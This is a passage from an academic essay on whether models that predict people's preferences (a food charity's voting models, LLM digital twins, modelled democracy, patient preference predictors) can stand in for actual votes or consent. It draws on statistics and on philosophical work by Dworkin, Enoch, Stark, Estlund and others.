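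Lee and colleagues' web application generated the training pairs at random from realistic ranges of the eight factors. They gave everyone the same 50 test pairs but don't say how they produced them. If they used the same application, the test measures how well the models handle new combinations of familiar values. It gives almost no information about how the models would handle the pantry that has just reopened after repairs, or any other case with an important feature that isn't one of the eight factors.

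Randomly generated pairs are probably also easier than the choices dispatchers face in practice. Two random recipients often differ so much that nearly any sensible model would pick the right one. But the dispatcher sees the top twelve from a database of 380 eligible recipients, and these tend to have similar scores. One donor and one volunteer who tried the tool remarked on how hard it was to choose between such similar recommendations. We should therefore expect the models to match people's choices less often near the top of the list than they did in the test. Participants may also care less about mistakes there, since they may see little difference between the options, but the mistakes still matter to the recipient that loses the food.

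The Moral Machine data offer much weaker evidence about individuals. Each user gave about fourteen noisy answers, too few to reliably estimate how one person weighs a long list of features. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) used the same data for an experiment in virtual democracy, but they trained one model per country and treated each country as a voter. Such a model may describe a country's respondents well on average, but it makes the same prediction for two people from that country who disagree.

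### Whether voting cancels the errors

A defender can accept that individual predictions are often wrong and still hope that the errors cancel when the system adds up the votes. Kahng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the Borda rule. They assume that each voter $i$ has a true ranking $\sigma_i^*$ of the options, and that the predicted ranking $\sigma_i$ is a random draw from a Mallows distribution centred on the true one:

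$$\Pr[\sigma_i \mid \sigma_i^*] = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\sigma_i,\,\sigma_i^*)}}{Z}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, $\phi$ is a noise level between 0 and 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. When $\phi$ is 0.5, each additional pair in the wrong order halves the probability of a ranking. With three recipients, the prediction would be exactly right 38% of the time and completely reversed 5% of the time.

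The theorem also needs a measure of accuracy, $\beta$, which is the probability that the prediction correctly orders a voter's favourite option and the option in place $\kappa$ of the true ranking. Kahng and colleagues take $\beta$ to be about 0.9 for the food charity, although only seven of the 14 learned models in the later test reached 90%. For any $\beta$ above one half and any $\varepsilon$ above zero, they prove that there is a constant $T$ with the following property. If the average Borda scores of two options differ by at least $2s$ in the true rankings, and $s$ is at least $T\kappa\log\kappa$, then the predicted rankings put the two options in the right order with probability at least

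$$1 - \varepsilon^{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of voters. In other words, an option with a clear lead will very probably keep it, and the chance of a reversal shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

The lead may have to be very large before the theorem guarantees anything at the charity's scale. If the 90% accuracy applies to recipients 30 places apart and the 23 voters have equal weight, the explicit bound in the proof is informative only when two recipients' average positions differ by about 160 places. Actual errors should be much rarer than this worst-case bound allows. In simulations by Kahng and colleagues, the chance of a reversal fell quickly as the gap grew, and there were no reversals at low noise levels. But they simulated 100 voters ranking 40 options, while the charity has 23 voters and hundreds of recipients. The charity's voters also have unequal weights, and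 by a standard measure their votes average out random errors about as well as 12 equal votes.

Kahng and colleagues prove that a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities lacks this protection. Suppose 53% of voters rank a pantry first and a shelter second, while the other 47% rank the shelter first and the pantry last in a long list. If the models swap neighbouring options 10% of the time, they will predict that about a tenth of the first group prefers the shelter, but that almost no one in the second group prefers the pantry, because those voters rank the two so far apart. The pantry's predicted support drops to about 48%, so it loses a majority vote it should have won.

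The Borda rule avoids this reversal because it would have favoured the shelter even with perfect knowledge of everyone's ranking. So the theorem guarantees agreement with a Borda count of the true rankings, but it doesn't show whether the group should use a Borda count.

How reliably a model predicts the result of a majority vote depends heavily on the size of the lead. Suppose nine people choose between two options and a model predicts each vote correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the real split is 5 to 4, the predicted majority is right only about 71% of the time, which is less accurate than the prediction for any one member. If the split is 8 to 1, it is right about 99.5% of the time. The table adds the same calculation for the charity's average accuracy of 83%, and a case in which the models are right 90% of the time but all make their mistakes on the same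 donations.

| Real split | 90% accurate, independent errors | 83% accurate, independent errors | 90% accurate, errors on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 71% | 63% | 90% |
| 8 to 1 | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |

When the models make errors on the same cases, the system gets a lopsided vote wrong 10% of the time, about twenty times as often as when their errors are independent. Separate accuracy scores for each model can't show whether their errors are independent.

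Kahng and colleagues also need independence for their theorem, because the proof multiplies the voters' error probabilities together, which is invalid if the voters share an error. If every model ranks large organisations 20 places too high, so does the average of the rankings, however many voters there are. Shared errors are a real risk at the charity because the designers gave everyone's model the same eight factors and the same straight-line formula. Some of the resulting mistakes may still cancel, since participants disagreed about whether large or small organisations should have priority, and a straight line may distort their views in different directions. But no model can distinguish the animal shelter from an otherwise identical soup kitchen, and adding more voters would not help if nearly all of them would have put the soup kitchen first.

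### How often people agree with themselves

So far we have assumed that each voter has one true ranking for the model to match. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people the same questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs less recognisable.

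The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with four features per patient and then with five. They analysed only participants who had given at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. For each repeated pair, they measured how often a participant made their more frequent choice. The score runs from 50% for someone who chose each option equally often to 100% for someone who always chose the same one.

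When almost everyone agreed on the right patient, individuals' consistency scores were 99% or more. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, the average scores were 86%, 86% and 88%. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer on at least one repeated pair.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. In the second study, participants could take back a choice in a confirmation window, and they did so in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer when they went against their usual choice, about 14 seconds on average for one pair of patients, compared with 9 seconds when they chose as usual. People changed their answers most when a model of their own preferences gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is a problem for fitting such models, because close calls are the most informative about where a person draws the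 line.

This instability limits how accurate any model can be, but it also makes models look better compared with a person's own earlier answers. Take someone who gives her usual answer to a hard pair 86% of the time. A perfect model, which always predicts her usual answer, would match 86% of her fresh answers. Her own answer from another day would match only $0.86^2 + 0.14^2$, or about 76%. A good model can predict a person better than her own last answer does because it draws on many choices and averages out the fluctuations.

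The same applies to a group. If nine people usually split 5 to 4 and each gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a live vote will match the usual majority only about 66% of the time. On such close questions, accurate models might identify the group's settled view as well as a meeting would. We don't know how close the charity's models come to the limit set by participants' own inconsistency, because Lee and colleagues report no test in which participants answered the same question twice. On easy pairs, where the kidney participants were almost perfectly consistent, an accuracy of 83% would leave a lot of room for improvement.

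Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models gave the same answer across every possible pair of patients. With random forests, a flexible type of model, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting, since models trained on a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only about 88%. Models of two different people agreed on 75% of pairs in the first study and 73% in the second.

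The gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with strangers is probably wider than the small one measured here. The researchers trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, but trained the same-person models on only one session each. With less data, the same-person models were noisier, which probably lowered their agreement. The figures still show that an accuracy of around 75% is weak evidence that a model has captured anything particular to the individual.

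A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), confirms that answers change. It recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions of kidney decisions and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and fitted models both shifted a lot, and those errors grew over time.

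Some participants took fewer factors into account in later sessions, while others varied without any clear pattern. If a volunteer at the charity has thought again and decided that size shouldn't matter, a model trained on last month's choices is out of date. If she was just tired when she gave her latest answers, last month's model may represent her better. Choices alone don't reveal which of these happened, and so the designers can't tell from an accuracy score whether a wrong prediction was a failure to follow her views or a refusal to follow her mood. (Keswani and colleagues likewise ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither.)

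### Asking for rules and asking for choices

The way researchers ask the question can also change a person's answer. The clearest case is the staff member Lee and colleagues label F3, whose written rules and pairwise choices had different priorities. Many other participants found the comparisons emotional because they thought of organisations they knew. One said that writing rules felt "robotic", and another found it easier for that reason.

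Lee and colleagues explain this with a psychological theory that people focus on different things when they think about a decision abstractly than when they picture it concretely. On this theory, each method draws attention to some considerations and away from others, so neither is simply the more accurate way to discover a fixed opinion.

F3's learned model matched 46 of her 50 fresh answers, and her written rules matched 43. Whenever the two models disagreed, one of them got her answer wrong, so they disagreed on at most 11 questions and agreed on at least 39. Yet F3 saw their priorities as different, one operational and one centred on equity. That difference could decide which neighbourhoods get food over a year, but it barely shows in the accuracy scores of 92% and 86%.

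The test also favoured the learned model because it used pairwise comparisons, the same format as the training data. If the researchers had instead asked F3 which general policies she supported, her written rules might have done better. Many participants had also retrained their learned model after writing their rules, so it may have done better partly because it reflected their most recent thinking. What F3 "would have said" therefore depends on how she is asked, though she herself chose the learned model over her rules.

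Even a model that gives the right answers may reach them differently from the person. In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues asked people to explain their choices and found several methods. Some participants ranked the features by importance, some ignored most features to keep the decision simple, and some gave each patient points. Six of the 20 were unsure of some of their judgments and said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients. Faced with such a case in real life, they might have asked for more information before picking a patient, but a fitted model always picks one.

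Keswani and colleagues argue that matching the process behind a person's judgments can matter more than matching the judgments themselves. One practical reason to agree is that people who simplify a decision may do so differently when the stakes or the available facts change, while a formula that matched their survey answers would stay the same. The participants seemed to sense this risk. Although 13 of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, 17 of the 20 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

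### Digital twins and the difference between a person and an average

Some researchers now try to predict individuals with large language models instead of weighted sums. They give the model a written description of a particular person and ask it to answer as that person would, a setup they call a digital twin. Digital twins could account for things that a list of eight factors leaves out. But their answers also draw on what the language model has learned about people in general, so it is especially important to check whether a correct answer reflects knowledge of the individual.

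*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes a test that can do this. It uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 people in the United States who completed four waves of surveys. In the fourth wave, they repeated 17 tasks from the earlier waves, so researchers can compare a digital twin's accuracy with how well people reproduce their own answers. Sixteen of the tasks are classic experiments on biases in judgment and one concerns prices, so success on them would not show that a twin can predict someone's views about fairness. But the same measurements would work just as well for a virtual vote.

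The study measures how often a twin gives the same answer as its human counterpart, and distinguishes this from two kinds of correlation. One shows whether people who score high on a question have twins that also do. The other shows whether a twin reproduces the pattern of one person's answers across many questions.

Group averages would hide these differences. If 60% of a group choose one of two answers, a program that assigns answers at random in the same proportion will reproduce the group result almost perfectly but match only 52% of the individuals. A program that always predicts the more popular answer will match 60% of them but get the group result badly wrong. The first program might be good enough for a poll, but neither could stand in for a particular volunteer, because neither has any information about individuals.

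The last measurement is how the size and direction of a twin's error relate to the person's real answer. Suppose one person rates a policy 9 out of 10 and her twin rates it 7, while another rates it 2 and his twin rates it 4. The people and the twins both average 5.5, but the twins' ratings are closer to the middle. In a virtual vote, such errors would understate the views of the people furthest from the average, and comparing group averages would not reveal the problem.

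## If the prediction is correct, does it count as consent?

Suppose the models never make a mistake. Whenever a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks the recipients exactly as she would have ranked them herself that day. No real model comes close to this (the food charity's learned models mispredicted about one answer in six), but the assumption sets error aside. The remaining question is whether a participant who would have said yes has thereby agreed.

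The charity's participants judged which of two recipients should get a donation, so a perfect model of their answers predicts that a volunteer would pick the shelter, but not whether she would consent to a computer sending the food there without asking her. She could prefer the shelter and still want a dispatcher to decide, and almost all the participants were glad that a dispatcher would. A designer could also ask participants about this and fit another model to their answers, so we can assume that the perfect prediction covers both the recipient and the use of her model.

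People also normally consent to things that are theirs to allow, and the bread isn't the volunteer's. But designers who give her model a weighted vote treat her as having a share in the decision. If she has one, can a correct prediction exercise it for her?

### An agreement nobody made

The best-known argument that it does not comes from Ronald Dworkin's reply to John Rawls. Rawls argued that people who did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions would choose two particular principles of justice. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin granted that they would, but asked why this should matter to people who never made the choice. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", whereas an actual contract is a reason to enforce its terms, even against someone who misjudged his own interests when he signed.

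In one of his examples, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can say, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it before the game." That may be true, but it only draws attention to how fair it is to abandon the hand, and he could have argued for that without mentioning an agreement.

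The same goes for a pantry manager who loses a donation and hears that all 23 participants would have sent it to the shelter. She can ask why. If the answer is that the shelter's clients are poorer and have waited longer, those facts support the decision equally well with or without a model.

In another example, a man doesn't know what his painting is worth and would sell it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. Any model trained on old answers risks the same mistake, but a perfect model avoids it because it predicts what he would say on Wednesday.

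Dworkin also makes an exception that helps the defender. If a doctor gives blood to an unconscious man who would have consented at that moment, the man has lost nothing by not being consulted, because his will already favoured the treatment. A perfect prediction of a volunteer's present view looks more like this case than like the painting. But unlike the patient, the volunteer can answer. The designers don't ask her because constant questions would take too much of everyone's time. This is a good reason to let someone or something else decide, but it doesn't make the result her decision.

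Dworkin objects to treating an imagined agreement as if it bound people in the way a real one does. He does not reject all hypothetical reasoning, and he used it in his own theory of justice, as Clayton (2015) notes in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*.

### What an act of consent does

Consent can make a trespasser into a guest. Philosophers call this a normative power, the ability to change what people may or must do by an act meant to change it. David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains why nothing seems able to substitute for actual consent. A power has its effect only when someone exercises it, so the fact that a person would have exercised it seems to make no difference.

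Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague is away, and you want a book from her office. She would gladly lend it if you asked, but she would resent your taking it without asking. Even though you correctly predict that she would say yes, you shouldn't take the book.

A defender can object that we should instead predict whether she would agree to your taking the book without asking, and she wouldn't. But a correct prediction about that isn't always consent either. Your bank might correctly predict that you would move your savings to a better account and that you wouldn't mind if it moved them without asking. If it then moves them, you may be pleased, and you may not bother to complain, but the bank had no right to move the money until you told it to.

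The right to consent is valuable partly because its holder can refuse for any reason, including a bad one. A volunteer might withhold her vote because she is tired, or to protest how the charity treats its drivers. If her refusal counted only when others approved of her reasons, they would hold the power and she would only be advising them. A perfect model could predict her protest and change the ranking accordingly, but she would not actually have protested, and the charity's staff might never learn that she was angry.

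Even a perfect model doesn't leave her in control. Its output would have been different if her views had been different, but it doesn't depend on anything she does. The charity decides when to run the model, which recipients to enter and whether to follow the result. She has no more control than someone whose signature is forged only on documents they would have signed.

### A justification without an obligation

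In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, Cynthia Stark (2000) accepts that hypothetical consent does not bind anyone and argues that it was never supposed to. She gives the example of a stranger who weeds her garden and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to that price. He has no right to the money, though he would if she had actually hired him.

On Stark's view, theories like Rawls's use hypothetical consent to show which political principles are justified. The imagined choosers are fully rational, know what people need, and in some theories lack information that should not affect the choice. If such people would choose a principle, actual people have reason to accept it. She also rejects Dworkin's suggestion that the agreement adds nothing to the argument. In Rawls's theory, she argues, the principles are just because people would choose them under fair conditions, so we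 can't establish that they are just without appealing to the agreement.

Stark calls principles that pass this test legitimate, but she doesn't think passing it is enough to give a state the right to enforce them. That right requires a separate argument that people are obligated to obey, such as one based on a natural duty to support just institutions. For example, an American can accept that Canada has a legitimate government without owing it military service.

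Suppose the charity adopts the principle that no organisation should wait three months for food while a similar one nearby gets a delivery every week. People who didn't know whether they would be donors, drivers or hungry clients might all choose it, and Stark's argument would then support sending the next load to the pantry that has waited. The 23 models don't contribute to this argument, because they describe actual people with particular jobs, habits and loyalties. Even knowing exactly what those people would say doesn't establish what Stark's idealised choosers would say. If the models' verdict agrees with the principle, the principle justifies it, and the charity could have relied on the principle without recruiting any participants.

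Stark's argument can include the pantry clients more easily than the actual system can, because its idealised choosers have to consider everyone's position. But even if the clients had reasons to accept a principle, that would not mean they had consented to it. Stark points out that surgery performed against a patient's will isn't voluntary, however good her reasons for having it.

### Respect for what matters to a person

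Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter for the person's own sake, and he begins with the strongest argument that it can't. Applied to the food charity, the argument would run as follows:

1. It is permissible to send the bread to the shelter because the volunteer would agree to it.
2. She would agree because the shelter's clients are poor and have waited a long time.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, the first holds because of the third.
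4. So it is permissible to send the bread to the shelter because its clients are poor and have waited a long time, and her agreement does no work.

Enoch accepts that the underlying reasons support the decision, but denies that the agreement must therefore add nothing. Sometimes it doesn't matter why a person would agree. An unconscious patient might want a blood transfusion because she fears death, loves her family or has a paper to finish. If any of these reasons would make the transfusion permissible, the best explanation of why it is permissible is that she would consent, which is true in each case.

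This reply is weaker when the decision is where to send bread. If the volunteer would pick a shelter because her brother runs it, we would not normally treat that as a reason to send food there. Her actual vote for that shelter might still count, because voting rules usually let people vote for bad reasons. But we could treat a predicted vote the same way only if we already knew that a prediction can count as her exercising her right to vote.

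Enoch then separates two things people may want from autonomy. Non-alienation is being able to live by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say over certain matters. He compares two unconscious patients who would refuse a transfusion, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch isn't certain what the doctor should do for the first patient, but he is sure that treating her is more troubling than treating the second. Her refusal expresses a commitment she identifies with, whereas the second patient may regard his fear as an obstacle. Hypothetical consent can therefore matter to non-alienation.

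A correct prediction cannot satisfy a claim to sovereignty. Enoch imagines his daughter keeping the salt from him at dinner for the sake of his health. His deepest values are not at stake, and she may be right about his health, but if he insists on the salt, the decision is his, regardless of what he would have decided under other conditions.

A food charity can use the idea of non-alienation. If a dispatcher correctly predicts that a Muslim volunteer would refuse to carry a load of pork, the dispatcher has a good reason not to assign it to her, or at least to ask first. Correct predictions can also keep the charity from attributing decisions to participants that they would disown. A volunteer who believes that people should eat before animals has a complaint if the charity says that she, through her model, voted to send edible food to an animal shelter. A perfect model would prevent that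 wrong, but representing the volunteer accurately would not by itself make her decision binding on a pantry that loses the food.

The data would also have to show which preferences a participant holds deeply, and pairwise choices don't record this. A model that perfectly predicted the choices of F3, the charity staff member, would reproduce her operational habits, but it wouldn't show whether she identified with those habits or with the priorities in her written rules. She could have told the researchers if they had asked her.

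If the charity has given participants a share in the decision, that share is a matter of sovereignty in Enoch's distinction. His account then supports the critic's view, because under it a participant's predicted agreement cannot replace their actual decision.

### Consent that it would be wrong to refuse

In *Normative Consent and Authority*, David Estlund argues that someone can have authority over a person who has not consented, and his argument does not depend on a prediction either. By authority he means the power to make someone morally required to do something by telling her to do it, usually within limits and subject to stronger reasons.

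Estlund's argument starts from cases where consent is void, such as when a person agrees at gunpoint. He suggests that a refusal can be void too. If someone is asked to accept an authority and it would be morally wrong for her to refuse, she comes under that authority as if she had agreed, even if she refuses. He calls this normative consent. For example, a nurse might take charge after a bus crash and tell an unhurt passenger to press on a wound. If it would be wrong for him not to accept her direction, he can't escape her authority by saying that he never agreed to take orders from her.

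On this view, whether the passenger is bound depends on what he ought to agree to. A model's accuracy is therefore irrelevant, because even a perfect prediction that he would agree or refuse doesn't determine whether he is bound.

Enoch thinks this version of hypothetical consent is especially vulnerable to the argument that the underlying reasons explain the authority without any appeal to consent. If the injured person's need makes it wrong to refuse the nurse's authority, perhaps the need itself explains why the passenger must obey. Edmundson (2011) objects that normative consent has too few of the virtues of real consent to establish political obligation. Estlund answered him and three other critics in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, so the theory remains defensible but contested.

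For the food charity, normative consent would require a duty to accept the authority of this particular system. Organisations that receive surplus food may well have a duty to accept some fair way of sharing it, because food spoils while they argue. A pantry that rejected every arrangement except one that favoured itself might be acting wrongly. But a rota, a lottery or dispatchers with better rules could also share the food fairly. It is hard to see why a pantry would be wrong to prefer one of these to a count of 23 models.

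The system's supporters could point out that it drew on the judgments of the people involved, which a lottery would not. That is a better argument for choosing the system, but it relies on those people's actual participation. Without that participation, normative consent would support the system because it is fair and useful, and would also support an equally fair and useful system built by strangers.

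### Replacing votes with informed preferences

In *The case for modelled democracy*, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) proposes to let a model's estimates of voters' preferences decide elections. The model would estimate what voters would prefer if they knew more about politics, which may differ from what they would say now. He worries that public ignorance leads to bad decisions, but he doesn't want to take the vote away from the ignorant. He presents the proposal as a pilot study that deserves further work, and doesn't argue that any country should adopt it.

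The method comes from the political scientist Scott Althaus. Interviewers ask people about their political preferences and backgrounds and give them a short test of political knowledge. A statistician then fits a model of the probability that person $i$ supports an option:

$$p_i(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bk + c \cdot z_i)}}$$

Here $k$ is a person's score on the knowledge test, and $z_i$ lists the person's other characteristics, such as age, income and religion. The program estimates $a$, $b$ and $c$ from everyone's answers. To simulate an informed public, it raises each person's score to the maximum, keeps their other characteristics the same, and averages the resulting probabilities. In a modelled election, this average would replace the count of votes.

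Ahlstrom-Vij illustrates this with Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership. He used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people, of whom 1,467 had given all the answers the models needed. He measured knowledge with four of the survey's six knowledge questions because the other two were too easy to be useful. Support for Remain was 49.4% in the sample and 48.1% in the referendum. He fitted three models that differed in which characteristics they held constant.

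| Characteristics held constant | Support for Remain if informed | Change from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Background, party identity and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 points |
| Background only | 55.7% | +6.3 points |
| Background, party identity, union membership and authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 points |

Remain narrowly loses in the sample but wins in all three models. Ahlstrom-Vij sees this as a sign of robustness and suggests averaging the results of all reasonable models when experts disagree about which to use. Here the average would be about 54% for Remain.

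The size of the change still varies by a factor of two and a half. If support before correction had been 46%, a shift of 5.1 points would have produced a win and a shift of 2.5 points a loss. The choice of variables could therefore decide a referendum, and that choice isn't purely statistical. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave out authoritarian attitudes because becoming informed might change how they develop, and holding them constant would hide that effect. Someone who considers these attitudes part of who a voter is could reasonably disagree.

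### How a corrected preference differs from a predicted one

Unlike the food charity's models, modelled democracy is meant to depart from what a person says. A model that perfectly predicted how people actually voted would leave support for Remain at 49.4%, making the exercise pointless. Asking a voter can't test the corrected estimate, because it describes what she would prefer if she were fully informed.

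The estimate is also less specific to her as an individual. Two people with the same background and knowledge score receive the same probability, even if one voted Leave and the other Remain. Each person's vote affects the result only as one of the 1,467 observations that the program uses to estimate the general pattern. Despite their faults, the charity's individual models have a better claim to describe what a particular participant thinks.

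Ahlstrom-Vij defends the correction by arguing that a person's real preferences are her informed ones. He imagines a voter who chooses a policy that cuts immigration because she thinks the cut will help the economy. She later learns that immigration tends to help the economy, and regrets her choice. If asked, she would say the policy wasn't what she really wanted. On his view, her regret makes sense because she acted against what she had preferred all along. If she merely thought the policy was bad, he argues, her past support should trouble her no more than a stranger's.

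A simpler explanation is that it troubles her more because she was responsible for it. A woman who sells a valuable painting for $100 will feel worse than if she had watched a stranger do the same. Her regret shows that the decision was a mistake and that it was hers. Dworkin's remark about contracts fits this reading, since a person who miscalculates and signs a contract is still bound by it.

Some work on medical consent supports this view. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision less autonomous. A research talk, *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, reports studies in which ordinary people treated consent as valid when the person was capable of deciding for herself, even if the particular decision was irrational or out of character. These findings count against the idea that people naturally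 regard an uninformed choice as somebody else's, though popular opinion doesn't settle the philosophical question, and many ethicists think consent requires the person to be better informed.

Ahlstrom-Vij denies that his proposal is paternalistic, because votes affect other people and a voter has less claim to be left alone than someone choosing a career or a spouse. That is a fair reason to restrict the harm voters can do to one another, and it would also apply to donated food, which goes to people other than those judging where it should go. But a reason to limit someone's power doesn't show that she used that power when a model produced a better answer.

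### Voting and being heard

Some philosophers hold that a system without voting can't be a democracy. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that voting is valuable as a way to get government that serves people's preferences. If modelling does this better, he is willing to give up the traditional definition of democracy. His reply succeeds if votes have no other value. Anyone who thinks a vote also gives each citizen a share of control over those who govern her will see a loss even when the policies improve, just as Enoch loses something when his daughter is right about the salt.

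Ahlstrom-Vij takes more seriously the worry that people would not feel heard. A protest movement might secure a referendum on its demands, only for the model to find an informed majority against them. In an ordinary vote, the losers would at least know that their side had voted and been outnumbered. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that modelled democracy would replace a brief visit to the polling station with a long interview about each voter's beliefs and reasons, followed by feedback on her political knowledge. He cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to obey when they feel that the authorities have listened, even if the decision goes against them.

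The food charity's openness made its algorithm seem fairer to the participants, but the researchers had tried to reproduce the participants' views and had let them inspect the results. A voter might react differently if an interviewer listened carefully to her for an hour and a program then counted her as probably supporting the other side. Even if she accepted this, her feeling of being heard would be evidence that she saw the process as legitimate, but people can be heard without being given any power.

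Estlund raises another problem for political schemes that favour educated opinion: education may go together with a bias that nobody has noticed. Ahlstrom-Vij measures knowledge directly instead of using education as a proxy, but he accepts that the same problem could affect his models. He replies that requiring certainty would disqualify every electoral system, since ordinary elections also suffer from low turnout, technical failures and unfair districts. He is right that the mere possibility of bias is not enough to reject a method. But when an election goes wrong, investigators can often check the result against the ballots people cast, whereas a simulation distorted by an unnoticed bias can't be checked this way because nobody cast the informed votes it estimates.

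### Evidence and the right to decide

A polling company that could predict every vote perfectly would know the exact result of an election the evening before. Publishing that result wouldn't give the winner the office. Only the votes cast the next day would do that, even though they would match the prediction exactly.

A prediction is evidence of what someone thinks. Anyone can collect such evidence from any reliable source and replace it when more accurate evidence becomes available. But to vote or consent is to exercise a right, and only the person who holds that right, or someone she has authorised, can do so. Her choice counts within the limits of her right even if it is careless, badly informed or poor evidence of what she believes.

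Making a model better at capturing a person's settled view can make it worse at matching how she actually votes. Suppose a volunteer usually puts poor neighbourhoods first, but today, after a long shift, she votes for the nearest pantry. A researcher who wants to know her settled view may learn more from a model trained on her earlier answers than from today's vote. But if she had the right to cast that vote, the charity should count it for the nearest pantry. Before counting it, the charity can show her the model's answer and ask whether she wants to change her mind.

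## Does medicine's use of predicted preferences support the claim?

Hospitals seem to be an exception to the rule that only a person, or someone she has authorised, can exercise her rights. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, her doctors try to find out what she would have chosen, and they may switch off her ventilator because her family is sure she would have refused it. A defender of the inheritance claim can reasonably ask why a predicted choice is good enough for that decision but not for one about a load of bread.

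### Who decides for a patient who can't

Doctors in this position apply a standard called substituted judgment, under which whoever decides for a patient should make the decision the patient would have made if able. In an example from Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, a comatose patient may need dialysis. His surrogate (the person who decides on his behalf) should try to work out what he would have decided, even if she would choose differently for herself. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides the standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that it is right to decide the same way, but neither part settles who makes the decision.

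In the United States, separate rules determine whose instructions or decisions doctors follow when a patient can't decide for herself. Doctors first look for instructions from the patient, such as an advance directive, which records the treatments she would want or refuse. If she left none, or they don't cover the situation, doctors turn to the person she appointed to decide for her. If she appointed nobody, most states have a fixed list of relatives who can decide, typically starting with the spouse and the adult children.

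Advance directives, appointed proxies and next of kin get their authority from different sources. A directive is the patient's own decision, made in advance. An appointed proxy gets authority from the patient, an idea that *Surrogate Decision Making*, a review for healthcare providers, traces to the English common law of agency, which lets one person act for another. Ordinary agency lapses when the person who granted it loses capacity, so legislatures had to create a durable form that continues afterward. The law gives authority to a next of kin, such as an eldest son, even though the patient may never have done anything to put him in charge.

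In all three cases, someone has the power to decide before anyone makes a prediction, and substituted judgment governs how a surrogate should use that power. A nurse who predicts a patient's wishes better than the patient's husband does has no right to overrule him. A prediction can still limit the husband's power, because doctors can go to court if he demands treatment that his wife would plainly have refused. But the inheritance claim requires the prediction to be the source of the power, and in a hospital a prediction doesn't give anyone the power to decide.

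### How accurate surrogates are

The accuracy figures support this reading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by the same three researchers, pooled 16 studies. Each study asked patients whether they would want a particular treatment in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did better on scenarios about the patient's current health (79%) than on those involving dementia (58%), according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, which summarises the review.

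Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. The second finding is less secure. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies on dementia and cognitive impairment, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with markedly higher accuracy. Across the review, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

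Even these figures can overstate how well surrogates know a patient's wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have scored 97.5%. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.18. The surrogates knew what people generally want but showed little sign of knowing which patients would not want the drug.

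The 2006 review concludes that the data undermine the claim that surrogates' ability to predict patients' preferences justifies relying on them. Yet hospitals still rely on them, and a proxy the patient chose keeps her authority even though she predicts no better than a relative assigned by law. The food charity's learned models matched 83% of the answers given by the people they were fitted to. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but if accuracy conferred authority, a volunteer's model might have a better claim to cast her vote than her husband would to decide about her ventilator, which few people would accept.

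### Replacing the family's guess with a statistical one

If surrogates are often wrong, a computer might do better. Shalowitz and colleagues tested the idea in 2007 with a very simple rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise predicts a refusal. The rule uses no information about the individual at all. It was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. (Both figures exceed 68%, probably because the scenarios that suited the comparison were easier.)

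Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical treatments and record each person's age, gender, religion, education and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient probably wants, based on the answers of people like her.

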